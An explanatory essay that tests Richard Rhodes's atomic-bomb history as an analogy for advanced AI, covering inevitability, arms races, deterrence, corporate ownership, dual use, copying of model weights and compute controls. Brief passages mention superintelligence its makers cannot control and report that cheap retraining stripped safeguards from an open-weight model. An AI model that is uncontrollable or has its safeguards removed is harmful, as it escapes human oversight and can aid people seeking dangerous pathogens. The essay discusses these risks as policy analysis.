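# Richard Rhodes's comparison of AI with the atomic bomb: where it holds and where it breaks

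## What Rhodes said about AI and the bomb

Richard Rhodes is an American historian best known for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), which covers the physics, the scientists and the wartime programme behind the first nuclear weapons. Many people who build artificial intelligence have read it as a guide to their own situation. They see themselves in its account of a small group of scientists who found an enormous source of power, saw early what it could do, and built a weapon from it because they feared that someone worse would build one first. The bomb comparison is the claim that the making of the atomic bomb tells us something useful about the making of advanced AI. Rhodes made this comparison in interviews in 2023, but only briefly and at his interviewers' prompting, and other people supplied most of the detailed parallels.

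The book won a Pulitzer Prize and a National Book Award. It grew into a four-volume history of nuclear weapons that took Rhodes three decades, according to Publishers Weekly (2010). The physicist William Higinbotham pointed out in his review, *More Than a History of the Bomb*, that almost half of the first volume's 788 pages concern atomic research from the Curies to the discovery of fission. Rhodes was a novelist and magazine writer who had taken one college course in "physics for poets". In a 2023 interview, *Richard Rhodes*, he told the podcaster Joseph Walker that he prepared by reading the original papers in nuclear physics up to 1939. He then interviewed the surviving scientists, and two Nobel laureates corrected the science in his proofs.

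### The bomb in brief

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei. They hoped to make elements heavier than uranium but found much lighter ones. Lise Meitner, a physicist who had worked with them until she fled Nazi Germany, worked out why with her nephew Otto Frisch in Sweden. A uranium nucleus is more like a balloon full of water than the hard object physicists had pictured, and it barely holds together because its 92 protons repel one another. A neutron that enters it can make it wobble until it splits in two, and the halves fly apart with a great release of energy. Frisch named the process fission.

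None of this was secret. The chemists published in a German journal, Meitner and Frisch published in the British journal *Nature*, and newspapers around the world ran the story. One of Robert Oppenheimer's students said that within a week of the news reaching Berkeley, Oppenheimer had a rough drawing of a bomb on his blackboard. Rhodes thinks someone would have built the bomb sooner or later, and he also said so in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Richard Rhodes’ Interview* in 2013.

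A chain reaction turns fission into a weapon. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the idea in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that would sustain one. Each uranium atom that splits releases two or three neutrons. If two of them split other atoms, the number of fissions doubles with every generation. Eighty doublings give about 10²⁴ fissions, roughly one for every atom in half a kilogram of uranium, in about a millionth of a second.

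Ordinary uranium cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, the kind that can. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier but chemically identical, so no chemical process can separate the two. Engineers had to exploit the tiny difference in weight, either by steering uranium atoms with magnets or by forcing uranium gas through extremely fine filters thousands of times. The alternative was plutonium, which forms when uranium absorbs neutrons inside a nuclear reactor. Plutonium can be separated from uranium chemically, but producing it requires building reactors first.

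A bomb needs a critical mass of fissile material, either uranium-235 or plutonium. In a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Rhodes puts the critical mass at about 125 pounds (57 kilograms) for uranium-235 and six to eight kilograms for plutonium.

Producing those quantities was most of the work of the Manhattan Project, the secret US government programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946. Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, did not know which production method would succeed, so he built plants for all of them at once. One factory in Tennessee was a mile long, and its supervisors used bicycles to get around. The weekly output of the Tennessee plants went to New Mexico in a briefcase. By Rhodes's figures, the project cost $2 billion in the dollars of the time and employed some 600,000 people, including construction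 workers. Very few of the 600,000 knew what they were making.

Oppenheimer ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs. The uranium bomb used a cannon that fired one piece of the metal into another. Plutonium from the reactors reacted too readily for that and would have melted before the pieces met, so they surrounded a ball of it with explosives that squeezed it inward until it became critical. They didn't test the cannon because they trusted it and had no uranium to spare. The squeezing method was new, so they tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Oppenheimer named the test Trinity after a sonnet by John Donne, according to Fortune (2023). Three weeks later the United States bombed Hiroshima, and then Nagasaki.

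Rhodes thinks the popular story of the bomb puts too much weight on Los Alamos. In *Richard Rhodes*, a May 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that the government had played up the laboratory's clever physics to discourage imitators. Rhodes doubted that, because physicists in many countries had worked out the principles by then. But he agreed, speaking only about bombs, that the real obstacle was the material rather than the design. He said this was good "because it's damned hard to make that stuff" and because a government can guard it.

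### How the book reached the AI companies

About fifteen minutes into the interview, Patel told Rhodes that the book had become "a cult classic in AI" and asked whether he knew. Rhodes said he didn't. Patel explained that people working on AI had recommended the book to him because the progress of their own field reminded them of it.

People had compared the two technologies before that conversation. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) treated the making of the bomb as a case study for anyone trying to develop a transformative technology, with AI as his first example. He reasoned that nobody knows much about how such technologies will develop, so a well-documented case from the past is worth having.

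In the summer of 2023, while the film *Oppenheimer* was in cinemas, the book's popularity in the AI industry drew press coverage. Charlie Warzel profiled Rhodes for *The Atlantic* that July, in an article also headlined "The Man Who Wrote the AI Doomer Bible" ("doomer" is slang for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe). In August a computer scientist who had "heard great things" about the book posted *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* on a research blog and on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also recommends the book.

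People still use the book this way. In *Why would anyone build it?* (November 2026), the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita searched it for the reasons that Oppenheimer, Szilard and their colleagues gave for carrying on. He wanted to understand why people at AI companies keep working towards superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability in virtually every intellectual task, when many of them think it might destroy civilisation. He found the two groups' reasons "eerily similar". Like most of this literature, his essay draws on what Rhodes wrote about the physicists of the 1940s rather than on Rhodes's few opinions about AI.

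### The parallels Patel supplied

The best-known parallels in the May 2023 interview are Patel's. He first compared the scattered scientific hints at the start of the book to the beginnings of modern AI. In his account, just as Szilard noticed that a chain reaction was possible, AI researchers noticed that deep learning, which trains large networks of artificial neurons on data, could learn almost anything. Then came the scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how AI models improve predictably as developers make them bigger. Patel said that extending the curve by another two orders of magnitude leads to something that "looks like human level intelligence". He guessed that people in the field placed themselves at about page 400 of the book, which by Higinbotham's count is a little after the discovery of fission.

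Patel returned to the subject towards the end. He called Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, "basically" the Szilard of AI, because Sutskever had helped train a breakthrough image-recognition network in 2012 and had seen a decade ahead that larger networks might reach human-level intelligence. He also said that a friend with a rare skill for making an AI company's specialised chips run efficiently reminded him of the scarce engineers who separated uranium for the Manhattan Project.

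Some of these comparisons are closer than others. Szilard had an idea but no working example, and by Rhodes's account he began testing at the wrong end of the periodic table, with light elements such as hydrogen and lithium. Sutskever already had a working network and was betting that a bigger one would work better. Oppenheimer, who drew the bomb on his blackboard days after hearing of fission, is probably a closer match for the foresight Patel had in mind. The shortage of engineers is common to almost any large technical project done in a hurry.

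### What Rhodes said in reply

Rhodes neither endorsed nor disputed any of this in detail. His direct answer on AI was five sentences long, about eighty words, in a conversation of more than two and a half hours. He said there was little question that AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy", and that it was frightening many people while many others ignored it. Some people wanted to surround it with laws, he said, "which certainly we should do", and the same approach had had some success with nuclear weapons. He added, "But people have no idea what's coming, do they?"

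Rhodes gave no argument for the first of those claims, which is a large one. It is mostly about how big the change is, not whether it is good or bad. He compared AI with nuclear energy as well as nuclear weapons, and he firmly supports nuclear power. He did not say in the answer that AI could wipe out humanity or that it was a weapon.

Rhodes's remark about laws is better supported. He had discussed the nuclear record earlier in the interview, and that record roughly supports his phrase "some success." The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered countries help with civilian nuclear power if they gave up the bomb. Sweden, which had been working on a bomb, signed, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The treaty also committed the existing nuclear powers to work towards disarmament, but Rhodes said they made no serious start on that until the Cold War ended.

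Rhodes drew one parallel unprompted. When Patel first mentioned AI, Rhodes replied that they must later talk about unintended consequences, and he returned to the subject more than an hour and a half later. He said governments had wanted the bomb because they thought it would increase national power, but it limited that power by making large-scale war too dangerous to fight. He thought AI fitted into the same story, but did not say what its unintended consequence would be.

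Rhodes made another remark that bears on AI, though he was speaking only of physicists. Patel asked why some of the bomb's scientists had forecast its arrival so well and others so badly. Rhodes answered that the physicists he had known "really are not very interested in history or in the future". They cared about the current frontier of their work, and he wondered whether scientists were the right people to look ahead at all. This applies only partly to AI, since the researchers who pass his book around do so because they are thinking about what comes next.

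Later in 2023, Walker asked Rhodes directly where the analogy between the bomb and AI held and where it did not. Rhodes said he had thought about AI "a little" and gave no examples of either. He saw a more obvious analogy with moral panics over new media. People had feared that novels would corrupt young women and, when he was a boy, that comic books would rot his brain. Similar fears followed about television, video games and now AI. He expected the alarm over AI to settle down, as earlier alarms had. He was more worried that artificial things would eventually become so hard to distinguish from real ones that people could no longer tell lies from truth, and he had no idea what would happen then.

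The comic books are hard to reconcile with a technology at least as transformative as the bomb. Perhaps Rhodes meant that first reactions to an invention are a poor guide to its real effects, which would fit his interest in unintended consequences. Still, anyone who cites him in support of warnings about AI catastrophe has to ignore this answer. He also had little experience with the technology. He told Walker that he had asked an AI program for a thousand words on a nuclear subject, then for a version in his own style, and that the result was "gassy". He was sardonic about the companies too, imagining their leaders begging senators to regulate them and adding, "don't make me shut down. I'm getting rich here."

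Rhodes came closest to naming a difference between AI and the bomb when he answered a question that did not mention AI. Patel asked whether it made sense to call for "a Manhattan Project" for a new technology, and Rhodes thought it did not. People had called for one for cancer and much else, he said, but the wartime project was a special case because the basic science was already known and what remained was a vast engineering job. He added that nobody had founded a startup with investors' money to build the bomb: "This was a government project, and it was secret." The contrast extends easily to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both began as private organisations funded by others, but Rhodes did not draw that comparison himself.

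## Where the comparison holds: discovery, rivalry and unintended consequences

Rhodes said little about AI, but his account of the 1940s is the best support for comparing AI with the bomb. People who rely on the comparison usually have one of four points in mind: the bomb was inevitable, its builders feared a rival, nearly all of them kept working after the rival had dropped out, and the bomb changed the world in ways that governments had not intended.

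### Inevitability

Rhodes told Patel that the bomb was "essentially inevitable" even without the Second World War, though it might have taken longer. Any good physicist could see what fission made possible, and France, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and Japan all started thinking about a bomb soon after the discovery was reported. The Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez read about fission in a newspaper at the barber's, left mid-haircut, ran to his laboratory and reproduced the result with off-the-shelf equipment.

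In his foreword to the book's 25th anniversary edition, Rhodes dismissed the idea that the scientists could have hidden their discovery from the politicians and generals. They had found a fact about nature, and "the scientific method doesn't filter for benevolence." Tallarita quotes this line and thinks the same dynamics apply to superintelligence: if it is technically feasible, someone will very probably build it. He also sees that this argument makes it pointless to ask whether anyone should build superintelligence, which is convenient for the people building it.

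The idea behind the bomb was easy once fission was known. In the six years before, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction. Afterwards Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). Getting a government to pay for a bomb was much harder. Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, but the American effort then languished in a badly run committee. When British scientists sent a report of their latest results, the committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, had to fly to America to find out why nobody had replied. He took the results to the physicist Ernest Lawrence, and the two pressed the case in Washington.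 The United States went on to spend $1.8 billion in the last three years of the programme, against $15 million in the three years before.

No other country made a commitment on that scale. The Soviet project had about 20 scientists in 1943. The Germans seem never to have considered using fast neutrons, which a uranium bomb needs, and the Americans overlooked this for two years until the British told them. So Rhodes has good grounds for saying that every capable country would start work on a bomb, but finishing one by 1945 took a very rich country that was at war and frightened.

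Rhodes grants that peace would have slowed the bomb's development, but a delay of several years could have mattered a great deal. If the bomb had first appeared in the mid-1950s, there would have been no world war to use it in and, because Stalin died in March 1953, different Soviet leaders to negotiate with. Even if someone was always going to build the bomb, it wasn't settled when they would build it, who they would be or what precautions they would take. People at AI companies have some influence over all three for AI.

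It isn't clear that AI has an equally obvious path. By April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team had measured how many neutrons each fission released and found enough for a chain reaction. From then on, physicists had a theory of why a bomb should work. AI researchers have only the scaling laws. These have been a good guide so far, but they are trends, and researchers have no comparable theory to predict how far along the curve superintelligence lies. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, predictions about whether performance will keep rising with computing power seem to shift almost monthly.

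In one respect, the case for inevitability is probably stronger for AI than it was for the bomb. A partly built atomic bomb was useless, so someone had to persuade a president to fund the whole project. An AI company can sell each improved model and put the money into the next one, so superintelligence could be built without anyone making a single decision to build it.

### The race

By 1940 Otto Frisch, who had named fission, was in Birmingham with Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist. The British still classed them as enemy aliens and kept them out of top-secret discussions, so they passed the time by calculating how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. Their answer, one pound, was far below the 125 pounds that Rhodes gives, but it made a bomb look practical. They also estimated that a plant to separate the uranium would cost no more than a battleship.

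Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, then warned the British government that radioactive material from an atomic bomb would drift on the wind and kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use one. But they added that Germany might be building one, and that no shelter would protect people against it. "The most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb", they wrote, so Britain should start at once, even if it never meant to use the bomb to attack. Rhodes points out that they had thought of deterrence, preventing an attack by threatening an unacceptable counter-attack, five years before there was a bomb.

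Their argument did not depend on knowing what the Germans were doing. They thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had realized that separating uranium could make a bomb possible, and they urged secrecy for that reason. Britain would waste the price of a few battleships if they were wrong about the threat, but it could lose everything if they were right and it did nothing. That imbalance makes the argument very hard to resist, even when the evidence of a threat is thin. Critics say the AI industry now reasons the same way. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, accuses Dario Amodei of "if we don't build it, they will" reasoning about China.

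Germany was not close to building a bomb. Roosevelt approved the American programme in October 1941. In June 1942 the Nazi leadership decided against a crash programme of its own, because a bomb would come too late to affect the war and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. German physicists kept working towards a reactor. When the Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from Denmark in 1943, he brought a sketch that Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, had given him. Hans Bethe, a physicist at Los Alamos, looked at it and asked whether the Germans were trying to throw a reactor at them. The Manhattan Project therefore had no competitor for most of its life.

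Americans made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. Daniel Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. Secret estimates had persuaded him and his colleagues that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States already had about forty.

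Anyone who thinks they are in an AI race should check that the rival is actually racing before they speed up, by following where its researchers, money and computers are going. They should also distrust secrecy, because it can hide mistakes as well as discoveries. The US government classified the estimate of four missiles above top secret, so few people learned that the alarm had been false. Experts should be slow to give up their influence, since neither effort could have gone ahead without them.

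This is harder to apply to AI because the rivals are clearly real, whereas in 1943 they were largely imaginary. American companies compete with one another in public, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has shocked American observers with what it could do cheaply. Still, a good Chinese model doesn't prove that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence, so the advice to check still applies.

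The remedy, building a matching weapon, also carries over only in part. A British bomb could have deterred Germany from using one because Hitler would have had reason to fear it. If the danger is a superintelligence that its own makers cannot control, owning another one gives no protection, and hurrying to build it adds to the risk. Frisch and Peierls's argument applies only to the fear of what a rival might do with an AI that obeys it.

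### Momentum

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come with the British team, was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project because the German threat had gone. Rhodes told Patel that Rotblat left in May 1945, when he heard of Germany's defeat. But the biographical study *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that he learned "towards the end of 1944" that the Germans had abandoned their project long before. He decided that his presence was no longer justified, and resigned.

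Rhodes says Rotblat went home when the war in Europe ended, but by his own account Rotblat left a few months earlier, while Germany was still fighting, because his particular reason for building a bomb no longer applied. He may also have had another reason, since The Independent reported that he had overheard an American general say the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

Leaving was not easy for Rotblat, who later shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament movement. According to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about Pugwash's history, security officials compiled a thick dossier accusing him of spying, his belongings disappeared on the train home, and he was not free to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. His colleagues, who were best placed to follow his example, therefore never heard his reason from him.

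Rhodes did not really explain why the others stayed. Later in the interview he said the scientists he had met had "been down the road so far" that they no longer thought in terms of regret. Inertia was surely part of it, since people who are close to finishing something want to see whether it works. But some had a reason that did not depend on Germany. The war against Japan continued, and Oppenheimer had told recruits that the work would certainly end this war and might end all war. Others objected without leaving. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck sent the Secretary of War a report on the consequences of using the bomb. In July about 70 scientists signed a petition from Szilard asking the president not to use it unless Japan had refused to surrender. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, kept the petition from reaching President Truman.

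*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an essay published by Common Dreams on 4 December 2026, argues that the lesson for AI is that scientists have considerable influence, and with it a profound moral and political responsibility. The record of the bomb project supports the claim about influence better for the start of the project than for the end. A single visit from Oliphant in 1941 helped to get the project moving, but by the summer of 1945 a letter with seventy signatures failed to reach the president. If AI is similar, researchers have the most power before the industry commits large sums of money, which it did some time ago.

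Some AI researchers do leave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who trained new models at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither Anthropic nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives" (Philbrick, 2026). Rotblat could not have told even the colleagues working beside him why he was leaving. Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems act as people intend. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but that he believed the company was trying its best.

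This looks a lot like Los Alamos, but AI researchers have not learned that their rivals have stopped, as Rotblat learned about Germany in 1944. Those who stay because they think someone less careful would otherwise take the lead can still point to competitors. Their reasoning may be bad, but they have not carried on after their stated reason disappeared. If the other companies stopped, we would see whether these researchers stopped too.

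### Unintended consequences

To support his claim that the bomb limited national power, Rhodes uses a graph of war deaths. Deaths rose almost exponentially from the eighteenth century to 1943, when about 15 million people died in the war and the Holocaust. The figure then fell to between one and two million a year and has stayed there, below the six to seven million deaths he attributes to smoking.

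He traces the idea behind this to Bohr, who influenced Oppenheimer's view of the work at Los Alamos. Bohr saw the bomb as both a threat and an opportunity, because a weapon that could destroy civilisation might force countries to give up large-scale war. The opportunity depended on openness, since no government would go without the bomb while others might be building one in secret. In 1944 Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the bomb before anyone used it, but they rejected the idea.

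The idea of openness came back in 1946 in the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, which a State Department committee drew up with Oppenheimer as its teacher. No country would have bombs, and inspectors could visit any country whenever they saw the need. If they caught a country cheating, the others would have perhaps six months to a year to try diplomacy, then conventional war, and finally building their own bombs. Rhodes calls this deterrence with knowledge instead of weapons, and he thinks nobody has come up with a better plan. Patel objected that the cheating country might have a bomb before the diplomacy and the fighting were over. Rhodes accepted that the plan would not have worked with the surveillance of 1946, though he believes today's is good enough.

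The plan never got a proper trial. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations, added an army to enforce it and insisted that the United States keep its monopoly until everyone else had signed. Rhodes doubts that the Soviet Union would have agreed to any version while only America had the bomb.

Bohr's approach has modern followers. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese AI experts together at the US Capitol and called for common safety standards and progress towards a treaty against uncontrollable superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) describes a meeting at the Vatican that July, where Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders urged governments to halt the AI and nuclear arms races together. Like Bohr, neither group can bind a government.

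Doyle (2015), who had worked at Los Alamos for nearly 17 years, disputes Rhodes's argument that the bomb improved the world. Doyle mainly objects that Rhodes treats a correlation as a cause. Leaders who remembered two world wars already had reason to avoid a third, and alliances, trade and European integration may also have helped. Doyle adds that Soviet military archives show no intention of invading Western Europe, and that there had been longer pauses between major wars before.

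He also thinks the graph leaves out the most important column, the one a nuclear war could add after the latest year. Such a war could kill 300 million people in a day and two billion within a year or two. Nobody knows how likely that is, but a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of two billion deaths averages out to two million deaths a year, at least as many as in all the wars on the recent part of Rhodes's graph. Starting the comparison in 1943 also exaggerates the bomb's effect, because that was the worst year of World War II, the worst war, and deaths were falling before anyone had an atomic bomb.

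Rhodes acknowledges the danger. He told Patel that the odds of someone using a nuclear weapon in anger within 50 years were probably above 10%, and that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could starve up to two billion people. He was also alarmed that Russia was using its arsenal as cover for a conventional war in Ukraine. He and Doyle disagree mainly about how much the bomb has contributed to the peace so far, and Doyle is right that the graph can't settle that question.

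Governments may not have intended to build a weapon that would restrain them, but several physicists expected one. Frisch and Peierls described deterrence in 1940. Oppenheimer (1953), in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, recalled that at the first explosion he and his colleagues had the impression that it might mean the end of such wars altogether. These predictions count against the view that nobody can foresee what a new technology will do, and are better evidence that governments don't listen to the people who do.

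AI would probably not restrain governments in the same way. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, with Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, proposed a strategy of deterrence for AI in March 2025, according to Common Dreams. But deterrence works best when each side knows what the other has. After the first Soviet test in 1949, American and British aircraft caught radioactive particles on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington refused to believe that a bomb had been tested. According to the Modern War Institute essay, there would probably be no such signal for superintelligence, and people might recognise it only gradually. Deterrence also requires each side to be able to strike back after an attack. AI might weaken existing nuclear deterrence by helping one side find the other's missile submarines, though it might equally help the submarines hide by producing decoys.

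## Four differences between AI and the bomb

Researchers, rivals and governments may well behave as they did in the 1940s, but AI is very different from a bomb. Companies own and sell it, most of its uses are peaceful, anyone with the model file can copy it, and it has no equivalent of a test explosion to show that it works. Defenders of the comparison have answers to all four points, some better than others.

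### Private companies

The Manhattan Project had one owner and one customer, the US government. Companies now build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, with private money and sell it to the public. In 2022, Ord warned that companies might take the place of the national programmes in his case study. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two.

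The sums have grown much larger since then. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). It had already signed deals to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion for the year. Ord estimates that the whole American bomb programme cost about $30 billion in 2016 prices, so Anthropic's share sale alone could have paid for it roughly twice.

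But private firms also built much of the Manhattan Project. In his 2013 interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Rhodes explained how Groves recruited the chemical company DuPont to make plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State. DuPont was wary because critics had called it a merchant of death for making explosives in the First World War. Groves pressed the company hard, and according to the museum's *Corporate Partners* (2014), it agreed only after a call from President Roosevelt. DuPont did the work at cost plus a token fee of one dollar. The government protected it against any liability and kept all the patents.

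Other firms also had large parts. The Kellex Corporation designed the mile-long uranium factory in Tennessee, and builders had finished a third of it before Kellex had a filter good enough to use in it. Edgar Sengier, a Belgian mining executive, had shipped about 1,250 tonnes of rich uranium ore from the Congo to a warehouse on Staten Island. He told the State Department about it in the spring of 1942 but got no reply for months. The army bought all of it that September, as soon as Groves took over.

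Companies also worked on the bomb in the 1940s, but they had much less control than AI companies have now. DuPont's only customer, the US government, told it what to make and took everything it made, while an AI company chooses what to build, whom to sell it to and on what terms.

The investor Erik Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, imagines that in 1945 a startup called McBombalds owns the atomic bomb. Its boss, Oppenheimer, offers President Truman a demonstration at sea but refuses to let him use the bomb on cities. Any bomb Oppenheimer supplied would have a switch that disarms it near people. Torenberg was writing during a dispute in which the US government wanted Anthropic's AI for military purposes and the company was reluctant to provide it. He thinks anyone who takes the company's side has to explain why it deserves such power more than the government does.

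The story is persuasive only if AI is a superweapon, which people disagree about. But it does show a difference in ownership between AI and the bomb. Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan failed partly because the scientists who signed it didn't own the bomb. A company that owns its models can refuse the government, which then has to bargain with the company or force it to comply.

A company may not say no, since it has investors to satisfy. Public money creates similar pressure. Groves told a colleague that they would all spend the rest of their lives in Leavenworth prison if the bomb came too late to use. Szilard recalled Byrnes arguing that Congress would want to know what it had got for its money. Ord rightly calls this a terrible reason for dropping a bomb, but people who have spent a lot on something usually want to use it.

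Governments are also starting to intervene in AI. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) in the newsletter Transformer. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and another would put government evaluators inside the companies. None is law, and even if Congress passed all three, the government would have a veto over what companies make, which is much less control than Groves had over DuPont.

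### Dual use

In *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak rejects the likeness first because a bomb has only one use, whereas it is hard to think of a goal that AI couldn't help with. A more powerful bomb is simply more dangerous, he argues, but a more capable self-driving car is safer. In other fields AI helps both sides. Hackers can use it to find flaws in software, but so can the companies that sell the software, including flaws in obscure parts of a program that they never had time to check. Barak doesn't claim to know which side gains more.

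AI has spread as a civilian product. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026). No government would allow a weapon to reach that many people, and most of these users turn to AI for ordinary tasks such as homework or email.

Still, comparing AI, a whole technology, with the bomb, a single product, is a little unfair. Fission has peaceful uses too, as Barak notes in passing. A fairer question is whether nuclear power is easier to separate from nuclear bombs than an AI model's helpful uses are from its harmful ones.

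Klyman and Piliero think civilian and military uses are much easier to separate for nuclear technology than for AI. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, and nobody has to extract plutonium from its spent fuel. The United States therefore seeks agreements with nearly 50 countries under which they receive nuclear fuel and promise not to enrich uranium themselves.

The claim that the steps towards a bomb have no peaceful purpose goes too far. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to make new fuel, and the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a weapon. The first big reactors, at Hanford, made plutonium and dumped their heat into the Columbia River because nobody had time to turn it into electricity. But inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is. Fuel for most power stations is less than 5% uranium-235, and weapons usually need about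 90%.

Nobody can take a reading like that from an AI model. Patel raised a good example in an April 2026 interview with Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in a system designed to be secure. Anyone who finds a flaw can repair it or exploit it, so the helpful and harmful uses depend on the same skill. Anthropic separated them by deciding who got the model first. In Patel's account, it held back the public release so that American companies could fix their software.

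The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks that any deep enough understanding of nature is dual-use. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes how the developers of Evo 2, an AI model of genetics, tried to make it safe by excluding viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. As a result, the model is very bad at designing viruses that infect humans. But Nielsen is nearly certain that further training could quickly undo this. Some companies would have a good reason to do it, because gene therapies rely on viruses that can enter human cells. The bomb comparison therefore probably makes dual-use AI look easier to control than it is.

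### Copying

Every new atomic bomb needs its own fissile material. By Ord's figures, a uranium bomb took about ten tonnes of natural uranium, and at the end of the war the United States could produce enough uranium-235 for one bomb every two months. Knowing the design doesn't remove the need for material. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, said one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. According to Nielsen, that remark prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs, but they still couldn't get the material. Even the Soviet Union, which had a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs by October 1945, didn't test one until 1949.

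An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. An internet connection that carries a billion bits a second can send it in about two hours and 13 minutes, and the sender still has the original. If everyone who has a copy sends it to one new person at that speed, the number of copies doubles each round. After ten rounds, in less than a day, there are more than a thousand.

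Some companies give the file away, so anyone can download a very good model, though not the best one. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the French company Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, the same size as the example. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's "Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights" (December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose weights are not public. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests.

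Nobody can take back a model after releasing it, and its safeguards don't last. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open-weight model and made it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

However, a copied file is useless without computers to run it, which is the best defence of the bomb comparison. Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, might be the equivalent of fissile material. Even Klyman and Piliero, who think the differences outweigh the similarities, accept this similarity. Patel told Huang that compute is like enriched uranium, and cited estimates that China could produce only a tenth of the computing power that the United States had. He argued that this would matter even if China had an equally good model, because a million copies of an AI hacker are much more dangerous than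 a thousand. Huang called it "a lousy analogy." He said China already had plenty of chips, and enough spare energy to make up for their lower quality by using more of them.

Dario Amodei had gone further in January 2026, when he said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's Nukes To North Korea AI Chip Analogy*. Patel's version is better, because a chip is an ingredient and not a weapon. Huang replied, in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*, that a billion people have Nvidia's chips and that he recommends them to his family, which he wouldn't do with atomic bombs. That is a fair answer to Amodei but not to Patel, because a graphics card in a games computer is about as far from a data centre as a lump of uranium ore is from a bomb. Uranium is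 common too, and only the enriched product was truly scarce. The United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, but Ord says they couldn't have kept control for long because there is so much low-grade ore.

Groves used this scarcity. In 1944 he sent a team called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies, partly to find the uranium ore that had been in Belgium when the war began. According to Rhodes, Groves reasoned that once he had located all the ore, he would know Germany had not made a bomb from it.

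Nobody could do that with chips today. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) adds that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

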